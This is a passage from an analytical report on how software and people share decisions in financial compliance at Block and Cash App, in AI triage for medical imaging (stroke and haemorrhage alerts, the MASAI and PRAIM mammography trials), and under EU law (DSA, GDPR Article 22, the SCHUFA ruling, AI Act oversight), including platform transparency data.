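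Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to file a report. For reports filed between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed before an investigation began, and 129 days before Block filed the report. Some reports took more than a year. Suspicious activity could continue during these delays. The averages cover only alerts that led to a report, so they leave out any that were still waiting.

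Some thresholds were also too high. When using one supplier's data, the software flagged a Bitcoin transfer only if more than 1% of the recipient wallet's exposure was to terrorism-linked wallets, and it blocked the transfer automatically only if that share exceeded 10%. NYDFS objected that sending any amount to such wallets is illegal and that Block had no risk analysis to justify the thresholds.

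Block agreed to pay $40 million and accept an independent monitor for at least a year. The regulator credited it with spending heavily on clearing backlogs and adding compliance staff. Block's software had flagged possible crimes, but the people responsible for acting on the alerts reached them months late. The harm at Bank of America came instead from software acting against genuine customers without anyone checking.

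Automatic account locks also caused problems at Cash App. Its owner, Block, agreed in January 2025 to pay $255 million to federal and state regulators and defrauded customers, according to Payments Dive. In July 2026 it reached a further settlement, for $45 million, with 46 state attorneys general. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $45 Million from Block for Enabling Fraud* (2026) says that automated locks for suspicious transactions often kept users out of their accounts for weeks. Cash App had no real support line until 2021, so some locked-out users searched online for a number and reached criminals posing as its staff.

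Block must now have a person available by phone for at least 13.5 hours a day and by live chat for at least 18. These hours should help customers who can tell at once that a flag is wrong, but they may still face long waits. In mid-2020, Bank of America's prepaid card customers waited nearly two hours on average to reach someone who could take their claim.

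## AI triage and radiologists in medical imaging

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, still look at nearly every scan in hospitals, whereas card issuers let software approve or decline nearly every payment. Medical software mostly affects when a radiologist looks at a scan, what they notice and how many colleagues also look at it. A few products report normal scans without a radiologist. The evidence is better than for platforms, because researchers have run randomised trials and a patient's later diagnosis can reveal a mistake nobody noticed at the time.

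### From reordering the list to writing the report

In its most limited role, AI software decides only the order in which radiologists read scans. Viz.ai, a US company, makes software that checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and alerts the stroke team by phone. Software from Aidoc, an Israeli company, flags scans that may show bleeding in the brain or certain other conditions. If the software misses a case, the scan keeps its normal place in the reading order.

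Software can also mark suspicious areas in an image, much as Google's tool marked segments of video for moderators. In European breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, software can select the mammograms that need only one reader. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues reports without a radiologist for chest X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence, and radiologists read the rest.

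| What the software decides | Example | Who reads the scan | Regulatory status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of reading | Viz.ai, Aidoc | A radiologist reads every scan | US authorisation since 2018; European CE mark |
| Where the reader looks again | Transpara, Vara | One or two radiologists read every scan | Transpara: US clearance and CE mark; Vara: CE mark |
| How many people read | Transpara in Sweden | One radiologist for most scans, two for the riskiest | CE mark; US screening normally uses one reader anyway |
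| Whether anyone reads | ChestLink | Nobody, if the software reports the scan as normal | CE mark since 2022; no US clearance as of early 2025 |

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises alert software to notify doctors, but not to make the diagnosis. In the EU, a CE mark means the product meets the rules for medical devices, and the EU AI Act adds further duties. Neither FDA authorisation nor a CE mark determines how a hospital staffs its reading room. For example, a screening programme that has CE-marked software still has to decide whether to keep its second reader.

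### Stroke alerts

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often remove it through a catheter, and the result depends on how soon they start. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested Viz.ai's alerts at four hospitals in the Houston area. They switched the alerts on one hospital at a time, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. This design helps separate the software's effect from other improvements hospitals make over time.

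Among 243 patients who had the procedure, the alerts cut the time from arrival to the start of treatment by 11.2 minutes, with a plausible range of 4 to 18. The median had been 100 minutes. The software usually delivered its result within five minutes of the scan. It also gave the whole team a shared chat and a way to view the images on their phones, so the trial can't separate the flag's effect from the chat's. The researchers add that staff may have worked faster because colleagues could see when the alert had gone out.

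The trial didn't show that patients recovered better. After 90 days, 42% of those treated with the alerts on could live independently, compared with 32% before, but in a trial this small the difference could easily be chance. After adjustment, the data were compatible with anything from less than half the odds of independence to four times the odds. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, which is statistically significant but hard to credit to the software, because saving eleven minutes is unlikely to prevent 18 deaths per 100 patients. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation for the drop. The trial also included only patients who had the procedure, so it didn't count false alarms or blockages that everyone missed.

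Simpler before-and-after studies tend to report larger gains. The review *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* cites one with 262 patients in which treatment began 15 minutes sooner and transfers from smaller hospitals took 37 minutes less. The transfer figure is plausible, since a small hospital has to find a specialist elsewhere before it can move the patient. But stroke centres are always trying to cut these times, and a before-and-after study can't separate the software's effect from that of their other efforts.

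### Haemorrhage alerts

The results are weaker for bleeding in the brain. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Noncontrast Head CT Examinations* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) compared 9,954 scans from two periods at a US hospital, one without AI alerts and one with them. Reports on scans that showed bleeding took an average of 147.1 minutes without the alerts and 149.9 minutes with them. The product was Aidoc's, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

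Radiologists had little room to improve, as they were already right 99.5% of the time without the alerts. With the alerts they were right 99.2% of the time, a difference that could be chance. The share of scans without bleeding in which they wrongly reported it rose significantly, from 0.2% to 0.7%. Some radiologists may have accepted false flags, although the two periods also involved different patients. The published precision of 99.7% with alerts is inconsistent with the other figures, which imply about 97.5%.

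Bark, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System*, looked for a benefit to individual patients at a Swedish university hospital. The software, from Zebra Medical Vision, flagged 288 of 2,306 patients, and 82% of the flags the researchers could check were correct. Flagged scans didn't get significantly faster reports in any urgency category. Of 278 flagged patients, 140 got their report sooner than the typical unflagged patient in the same category, about the half expected by chance.

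Only 17 patients seemed to gain half an hour or more. All 17 were having routine scans, ten to monitor a known condition, and none needed emergency surgery or a higher level of care. The doctors who ordered the scans had already sorted them by urgency. An acute scan at night had a report in about 28 minutes with or without a flag, and the neurosurgeon often looked at it before the radiologist.

Alerts save far more time when a scan would otherwise have a long wait. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist Decreases Scan View Delay* compared scans that Aidoc's software flagged with scans it didn't. Radiologists opened the flagged ones 604 minutes sooner for outpatients, a 90% reduction in delay, and 38 minutes sooner for inpatients. For emergency patients the difference was 12.5 minutes, which could have been chance. In an older test described in *Machine Learning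 Applications in the Neuro ICU*, software moved routine scans with suspected bleeding to the urgent list and cut the median time to diagnosis from 512 minutes to 19, but nobody recorded whether those patients did better.

The pattern is what one would expect from LinkedIn's queue, because ranking helps most when the queue is long. In a hospital, however, the patients who wait longest are mostly those a doctor has judged least urgent, so alerts save the most time for patients who, on average, need it least. Outpatients with unsuspected bleeds are the exception. They may benefit a great deal, but they are too rare to show up in a study of a few hundred flags.

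How the alert reaches the radiologist may matter too. In the study by Savage and colleagues, the alert appeared in a pop-up window, and the radiologist could carry on with the current list. O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, found that moving flagged scans up the list did shorten the wait for a report.

### What a false alert costs

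At one emergency department in 2024, 243 of the 632 haemorrhage alerts were false, according to *False positive AI detection of intracranial hemorrhage on emergency department head CT*, a study summarised on Aidoc's website. The summary gives the precision as 72.2%, but the precision calculated from its counts is 62%.

Precision varies between hospitals partly because the proportion of scans that show bleeding varies. About a fifth of the scans Savage and colleagues examined showed bleeding, while true alerts in the emergency department came to under 3% of its scans. If the software finds 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 2% of the other scans, its precision is 92% when 20% of scans show a bleed but 58% when 3% do. A hospital that buys the software based on another hospital's results may find that a much larger share of its alerts are false.

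Each false alert takes up little of a radiologist's time. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) covered 61,704 head scans of US veterans that radiologists read remotely. A false alert added 1 minute and 14 seconds to the reading, according to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*. At that rate, 243 false alerts in a year would take up about five hours. Bank of America's false flags did much more harm because they froze accounts, whereas a false haemorrhage alert only brings forward a reading that would have happened anyway.

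False alerts have other drawbacks that the five hours don't include. When a false alert moves a scan up the queue, every patient it passes waits slightly longer. Radiologists who see many false alerts may also start to ignore the alerts. Del Gaizo's *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) lists the burden of false positives among the factors that determine whether radiologists find such a tool useful.

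### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

AI can save much more in breast screening than in head scans, because having two radiologists read each scan is expensive and very few of the women have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could choose which scans needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists.

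In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to display the marks only after a first look at the images. It gave the riskiest 1% an extra label, and radiologists were told to call those women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

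The software's makers had set the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would fall into each. For 10,000 scans, the expected number of readings was therefore

(9,000 × 1) + (1,000 × 2) = 11,000

instead of 20,000, a reduction of 45%. In the trial, only 7.2% of scans got a score of 10, so the saving should have been slightly larger, at 46%. It was 44.2%, mainly because the count includes meetings at which two radiologists discuss a difficult case. There were about as many of these in both groups, and the software did nothing to reduce them.

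The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The table's interval cancer numbers are calculated from the published rates. Doctors call the share of cancers that screening finds "sensitivity" rather than "recall", because in screening a "recall" is an invitation to come back for tests.

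| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

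Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 48,444 fewer readings and only seven more false alarms. The reduction in readings saves about 970 hours, or six months of one radiologist's work, at the rate of 50 readings an hour that the trial's researchers assumed in an earlier analysis.

The trial mainly tested whether single reading let more cancers through. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The best estimate was a 12% fall, with a plausible range from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The method therefore passed narrowly, but the trial doesn't establish that it prevents interval cancers. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the types with a poorer outlook (43 compared with 59), which is encouraging.

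The scores explain how one reader could be enough for most women. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported these figures for about the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
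| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Double reading went to 7% of the women, who had 85% of the cancers that screening found.

Lång and colleagues tried to use automation bias, which most designers try to limit. They showed radiologists the risk score from the start, hoping it would make them more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of low-risk ones. The radiologists evidently didn't simply obey the software, since they called back only 39% of the women labelled extra-high-risk, despite their instructions. Most of those they called back in the first part of the trial did have cancer. The researchers warn that reliance on the software could grow once people believe it is safe, and radiologists who rarely work without it may also lose skill.

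MASAI tested single reading, visible scores and marks together, so it can't show which one accounted for the extra cancers detected. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience reading screening scans, and all worked at one centre with one make of scanner. Dropping the second reading might be less safe in a programme with less experienced readers.

### Normal tags and second thoughts: PRAIM

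In PRAIM, a German study, two radiologists still read each scan, and AI software directed their attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers the study's 461,818 women at 12 sites and the 119 radiologists who read their scans. At least one author worked for Vara, which makes the software.

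Vara's software tagged 57% of scans as normal, and the radiologist could see the tag before opening the scan. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert appeared only if the radiologist judged the scan to be clear. It showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. This timing makes the alert less likely than a visible score to influence the radiologist's first reading. The remaining scans, about two in five, got neither a tag nor an alert.

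In the AI group of 260,739 women, the safety net issued 2,233 warnings to radiologists. The radiologist changed the decision in 1,077 of these cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read each scan and could have noticed a few of them. The study does not show what happened in the 1,156 cases in which the radiologist rejected the warning.

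After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They called back about the same share of women in each group. These results resemble MASAI's, but they depend much more on the analysis because the study did not assign women to the groups at random. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use Vara's viewer, and some used it to read all the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest.

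This made the two groups different from the start, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis when they discovered the habit. They gave more weight to comparable cases, based on which radiologists had read the scan and whether the software had tagged it as normal. Before this adjustment, radiologists called back 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the other. After it, the rate was lower in the AI group, at 37.4 compared with 38.3.

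That correction is sensible, but it can balance the groups only on what the researchers measured. If radiologists also switched programs because a particular scan looked difficult, the groups would still differ. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the software and found almost no effect. This is reassuring, but the plausible range ran from about −10% to +12%, which leaves room for some bias. PRAIM therefore shows that AI-supported screening ran at a dozen ordinary sites without an obvious loss of quality, but not that the software caused the whole 17.6% difference.

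It also can't show whether finding the extra cancers helped anyone, because the paper had no data on interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers were very early ones that hadn't spread beyond the milk ducts. Their rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Some early cancers would never have caused problems, and treating those harms the patient.

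### Leaving normal scans unread

Eisemann and colleagues also used the PRAIM data to estimate the results if nobody had read the scans that AI tagged as normal, as with ChestLink. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer readings and called back 15% fewer women than without AI. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, almost the same as the 17.6% increase when radiologists read every scan.

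Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged as normal, or about one for every 7,700 women. Those cancers would have been missed if radiologists had not read these scans, each of which took two readings. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably decide that their time would save more lives elsewhere, though that would be hard to explain to the women whose cancers were missed.

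Radiologists may also have missed cancers because of the tag. In the other group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000. In the AI group, they found 20, or 13 per 100,000. At the other group's rate, they would have found 36. They spent a median of 16 seconds on each tagged scan, compared with 30 on scans without a tag or warning. The tag is meant to speed up reading, and most of these scans were probably easy, but a radiologist who trusts it too much may miss more. The difference in detection rates is only just larger than chance would usually produce, and how radiologists chose their cases could also explain it.

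If the tag has this effect, having a person glance at every "normal" scan protects patients less than it appears to. But the 16 cancers that radiologists may have overlooked are far fewer than the 204 found after they accepted safety-net warnings.

The Swedish figures are similar. If nobody had read the scans with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists in the AI group would have been spared about two-thirds of their remaining readings, and screening would have missed at least six of 244 cancers. Radiologists would also have lost a chance to act on information that isn't in the image. Of the 440 women with scores below 10 whom they called back, 114 had reported a symptom such as a lump.

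None of this evidence carries over directly to chest X-rays. Breast screening looks for one disease in women who mostly feel well. A chest X-ray can show many diseases, and a doctor has often ordered it because something seems wrong, so the software has more to rule out and the patient is more likely to be sick. Under Elkan's rule, the threshold for leaving a scan unread should depend on the harm of missing a disease, and a missed finding on a chest X-ray could be anything from a healed rib to lung cancer. ChestLink deals with this by reporting only the scans with the highest confidence scores, but a more cautious threshold saves less work.

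### An answer that doesn't come from the reviewer

LinkedIn and Meta both judged their software by comparing its decisions with those of human reviewers, and Meta used its most experienced ones. If the software and the reviewers make the same mistake, this test counts it as correct. In breast screening, later diagnoses can reveal such mistakes, because a missed cancer usually keeps growing. The woman finds a lump, a pathologist examines the tissue, and the diagnosis goes into a cancer registry. Researchers can then match it to the screening scan that a radiologist or a program had cleared, without relying on the radiologist's judgment.

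Researchers can use registry data from the two years after screening to calculate its sensitivity. In MASAI, screening in the AI group found 338 cancers and missed 82 that appeared later, so its sensitivity was 338 ÷ 420, or 80.5%. YouTube has no comparable count of the violating videos that both its software and its reviewers miss, because no registry records them later.

Checking software against patients' later diagnoses, as well as radiologists' decisions, can also change how good it appears. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of Transpara using mammograms from Norwegian women whose later diagnoses were known. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which radiologists hadn't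 found at screening, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Judged by radiologists' decisions alone, the newer version was clearly better, but it had not improved at finding the cancers they missed. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the MASAI scans so that researchers can test later versions in the same way.

Some interval cancers grow after the screening, and others don't show up on a mammogram, so not every one is a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancer. The radiologists saw possible signs of cancer in 31% and nothing in the other 69%, but a faint mark is easier to see once you know that the woman had cancer. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate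 in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) also checked whether the software's marks were in the place where the cancer later appeared, since a high score for the wrong part of the breast doesn't mean the software found the cancer.

The haemorrhage studies had no such independent answer. Bark and colleagues compared the software's flags with the radiologists' final reports and didn't re-examine the 2,018 scans that the software had not flagged. Savage and colleagues had a panel review every scan on which the software and the radiologist disagreed, but only some of those on which they agreed. Either study could therefore have missed a bleed that both the software and the radiologist overlooked. Hospitals could look for such misses as screening programmes do, by checking which patients returned with a bleed within a few weeks.

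Follow-up is better at revealing cancers that screening missed than at showing whether the cancers it found would have caused harm. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the AI group over the next two years. The remaining 65 or so could be cancers that would have surfaced later, cancers that would never have caused trouble, or partly chance. Once doctors have treated a cancer, nobody can learn what it would have done, just as a bank rarely learns whether a payment it declined was genuine. Each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the ducts, which is a good sign because these are among the least likely to become dangerous. The next round of screening will provide a better test, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the software found them early.

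## European rules on human review and appeals

Three EU laws affect how organisations divide decisions between software and people. The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge a platform's moderation decisions and bars the platform from using software alone to decide those challenges. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of software alone to make important decisions about a person. The AI Act requires companies to design certain high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. None of these laws requires a person to check every automated flag, and a platform may remove a post before a person has reviewed it.

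### What platforms owe their users

The table quotes the DSA as the Council of the EU published it.

| Article | What platforms must provide | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Terms that describe how they moderate | "algorithmic decision-making, and human review" |
| 15(1)(e) | Published figures on automated moderation | "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" |
| 17 | Reasons for each restriction, including any use of software | "a clear and specific statement of reasons" |
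| 20(6) | Staff involvement in decisions on complaints | "not solely on the basis of automated means" |
| 21 | Access to a certified outside dispute body | "engage, in good faith" |
| 24(5) | A copy of each statement of reasons for a public database | "without undue delay" |

Article 17 covers demotion, lost payments and account suspensions as well as removals. It could therefore help authors who may not otherwise notice that LinkedIn is showing their posts to fewer people. But it applies only when a platform restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. A platform could argue that Article 17 doesn't apply when it ranks a post low for being dull.

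Under Article 20, users, including people who reported a post that stayed up, have at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", which is looser than requiring a person to read each complaint. If software drafts the answer and an employee approves it within seconds, the platform can argue that it complies. It would have a much weaker case if staff only looked at weekly statistics, because software alone would have decided each complaint. This distinction matters for YouTube's very fast rejections and for Meta, which hasn't said whether a person reads appeals about single posts.

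The largest companies could afford to have people read every complaint. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. At one minute each, reading them all would take about 540 people working seven hours every day for two years. TikTok alone has more than 3,700 moderators for the EU. Careful reviews would take longer, but there are far fewer complaints than flags.

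Article 12 also requires platforms to let users choose a means of contact that does "not solely rely on automated tools", so an AI assistant like Meta's can't be the only way to reach a platform in the EU.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to all kinds of organisations, including banks. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

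An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and an employee make the formal decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a version of this in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

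In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. They reasoned in three steps:

1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
3. The score significantly affected the applicant, because a low one led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

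The judges also wanted to ensure that someone could be required to explain the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't because it generally didn't know how the score worked. They added that Article 22 is a ban in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

The ruling depends heavily on the finding that banks rely strongly on the score. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court took this finding from the German court that had referred the case. The Court set no percentage above which reliance becomes strong. A lender that often approved people with low scores, for good reasons, would have a better argument that its staff made the decisions.

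The judgment's reasoning might also apply outside credit, for example to a company that sells fraud scores if a bank almost always refuses customers with high ones. One declined card payment may not affect the customer significantly enough for the rule to apply, but a frozen account probably would. The GDPR's introduction also mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise software to do alone.

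### When human involvement is a formality

The EU's data protection authorities addressed token reviews in joint guidelines revised in 2018. A person's involvement counts under Article 22 only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. It doesn't count if an employee routinely applies the software's result without influencing it.

Under this test, a radiologist who reads a mammogram with a risk score beside it is clearly involved, because they see the image and can reject the score. A newspaper moderator who reads 50 comments and approves 1,000 has made no individual decision about the other 950, although a rejected comment would rarely affect anyone enough for Article 22 to apply. Bank of America's fraud filter would have been a much more serious case in Europe because it froze accounts, and having an employee click "confirm"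 each time would have changed little.

How often a reviewer agrees with the software is weak evidence of whether the review is meaningful. Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 50. One employee confirms all 1,000 refusals. Another studies each file and corrects 40 of the 50 mistakes, but still agrees with the software 96% of the time. In SCHUFA, the CJEU relied on how often a low score led to refusal, a measure that would be nearly the same for both employees. A regulator could learn more by checking how long employees spend on each case, what information they see and whether they catch known errors.

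### The AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

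These are mainly requirements for the provider, the company that develops the system. A provider could meet them with good displays, instructions and an override button, but a hospital or bank could still give its staff too little time to use these tools. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also argue that a duty of awareness would be difficult to enforce. Their criticism is fair, since a warning about automation bias doesn't reduce reviewers' workload. However, Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

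Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, is the only kind of system that needs a fixed number of human checks. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule has exceptions for police and border control where applying it would be disproportionate under the law.

A system is high-risk if it performs one of the tasks listed in Annex III of the Act, or if it is part of a regulated product that an outside body has to assess. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the Annex III list is exhaustive. The list leaves out most of the software discussed in this report.

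| Software | Does Article 14 cover it? | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation of posts and reader comments | No | – |
| Machine-written news | No | – |
| Card fraud scores | No, if detecting fraud is the main purpose | – |
| Credit scores for consumer loans | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Fraud flags on applications for public benefits | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical imaging software | Yes, if an outside body has to assess it | 2 August 2028 |

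The fraud exception applies only to systems whose main purpose is detecting fraud, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. A lender couldn't escape the rules by adding a fraud check to its credit score. The law firm William Fry notes that the exception doesn't cover software that sets prices for life and health insurance.

The exception suits card issuers, which must decide in a fraction of a second, but it is hard to justify given the harm involved. The European Commission gives the example of software that flags possible fraud in benefit applications for a case handler to investigate. The software counts as high-risk even though a person decides, because a flag can cause benefits to be delayed, suspended or refused. A bank's fraud flag can do the same to a customer's wages. Article 22 of the GDPR is probably more useful to that customer than the AI Act.

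The Commission also treats a credit score as high-risk when the company that calculates it passes it to someone else for a decision, which closes the gap that SCHUFA's argument relied on. Software that only summarises medical reports for a case handler can be exempt from the high-risk rules if the handler has to review the relevant information in the reports. As with the data protection guidelines, the exemption depends on the person looking at more than the software's answer.

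Article 14 doesn't require a radiologist to read every scan. Oversight has to match the system's risks and level of autonomy, so ChestLink's maker could argue that monitoring and random checks are enough for chest X-rays that the software reports as normal. The duty doesn't apply yet, so regulators haven't had to settle this, and there is no evidence yet on whether Article 14 improves human review. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. EY lists medical devices among the products with the August 2028 deadline.

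### What the first comparable reports revealed

The DSA has produced evidence for longer. Platforms' early reports were hard to compare because each company chose its own format. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, and the first reports to use them appeared in February 2026. The European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that people could now easily compare how much platforms moderate in areas such as scams, and check the reports against the public database.

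Trujillo and colleagues did that check in May 2026 for eight platforms, using 630 million statements of reasons from the second half of 2025. The first three columns of figures below are what the platforms reported about their automated moderation. The last is calculated from them:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of tested items that were violations |
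|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | Roughly 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The last column suggests that Facebook and TikTok tested completely different samples, which makes their results hard to compare. Facebook appears to miss nearly half of all violations, and TikTok only 6%. Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary posts, few of which break the rules. TikTok's fit a set in which 964 of every 1,000 items were violations, although the company removes only about 0.4% of uploaded videos. The software would have wrongly flagged 22 of the other 36 items. TikTok may have tested mostly items that its systems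 had already picked out, in which case its recall leaves out violations those systems missed. Facebook's 52% recall could be the more informative figure, even though it looks worse.

Snapchat's reported accuracy is too low to describe the same set of decisions as its 94% precision and 95% recall, which together imply accuracy of at least about 90%. The company may have averaged results from different countries, which could explain the mismatch. Averaging could also distort the calculated shares for other platforms. The DSA requires "indicators" of accuracy, but Snapchat's figures show that a common template achieves little if each company can choose what to test.

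The largest platforms must also report accuracy for each official EU language, which could reveal whether software works worse in Slovak than in English. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Country figures are a poor substitute because people in countries such as Belgium post in several languages.

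The totals in the reports also differ from those in the public database. TikTok reported 259 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database contained 169 million. X reported 21 million, but the database contained none. For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the two totals were within about 10% of each other, so close agreement is possible.

The database is even less reliable on whether a person was involved. Meta reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark a single Facebook or Instagram decision in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it had usually made them on the day the content appeared, and Trujillo and colleagues consider X's labels implausible. They suggest that separate teams within a company may prepare the reports and the database entries and interpret the rules differently.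 That seems more likely than concealment, since a company trying to hide something would probably make its numbers match.

The median delay between a decision and its entry in the database was 18 days for TikTok and 31 for X, while LinkedIn and Snapchat had almost no delay.

### Appeals Centre Europe

Outside dispute bodies provide a different kind of evidence because their staff can look at the actual posts. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, covers six platforms and decides whether each one followed its own rules. Under Article 21, the decisions of such bodies don't bind the platforms.

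Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made about 10,300 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User won by default because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Centre reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
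| Centre reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of all decisions, but most of these wins don't show whether the platform was right. When the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. News reports can easily confuse the two rates. *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (Courthouse News, 2025), which covered the centre's first report, described users winning more than three in four cases as a sign of how often platforms "got it wrong", though it also noted that nearly two-thirds of those wins were defaults.

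The figure that attracted most attention in 2026 was the centre's 70% rate of disagreement with platforms over hate speech. The centre reviewed 1,433 cases in which someone had reported a post as hate speech and the platform had left it up, and it disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of them. The figure excludes default decisions, so it reflects a judgment about each post.

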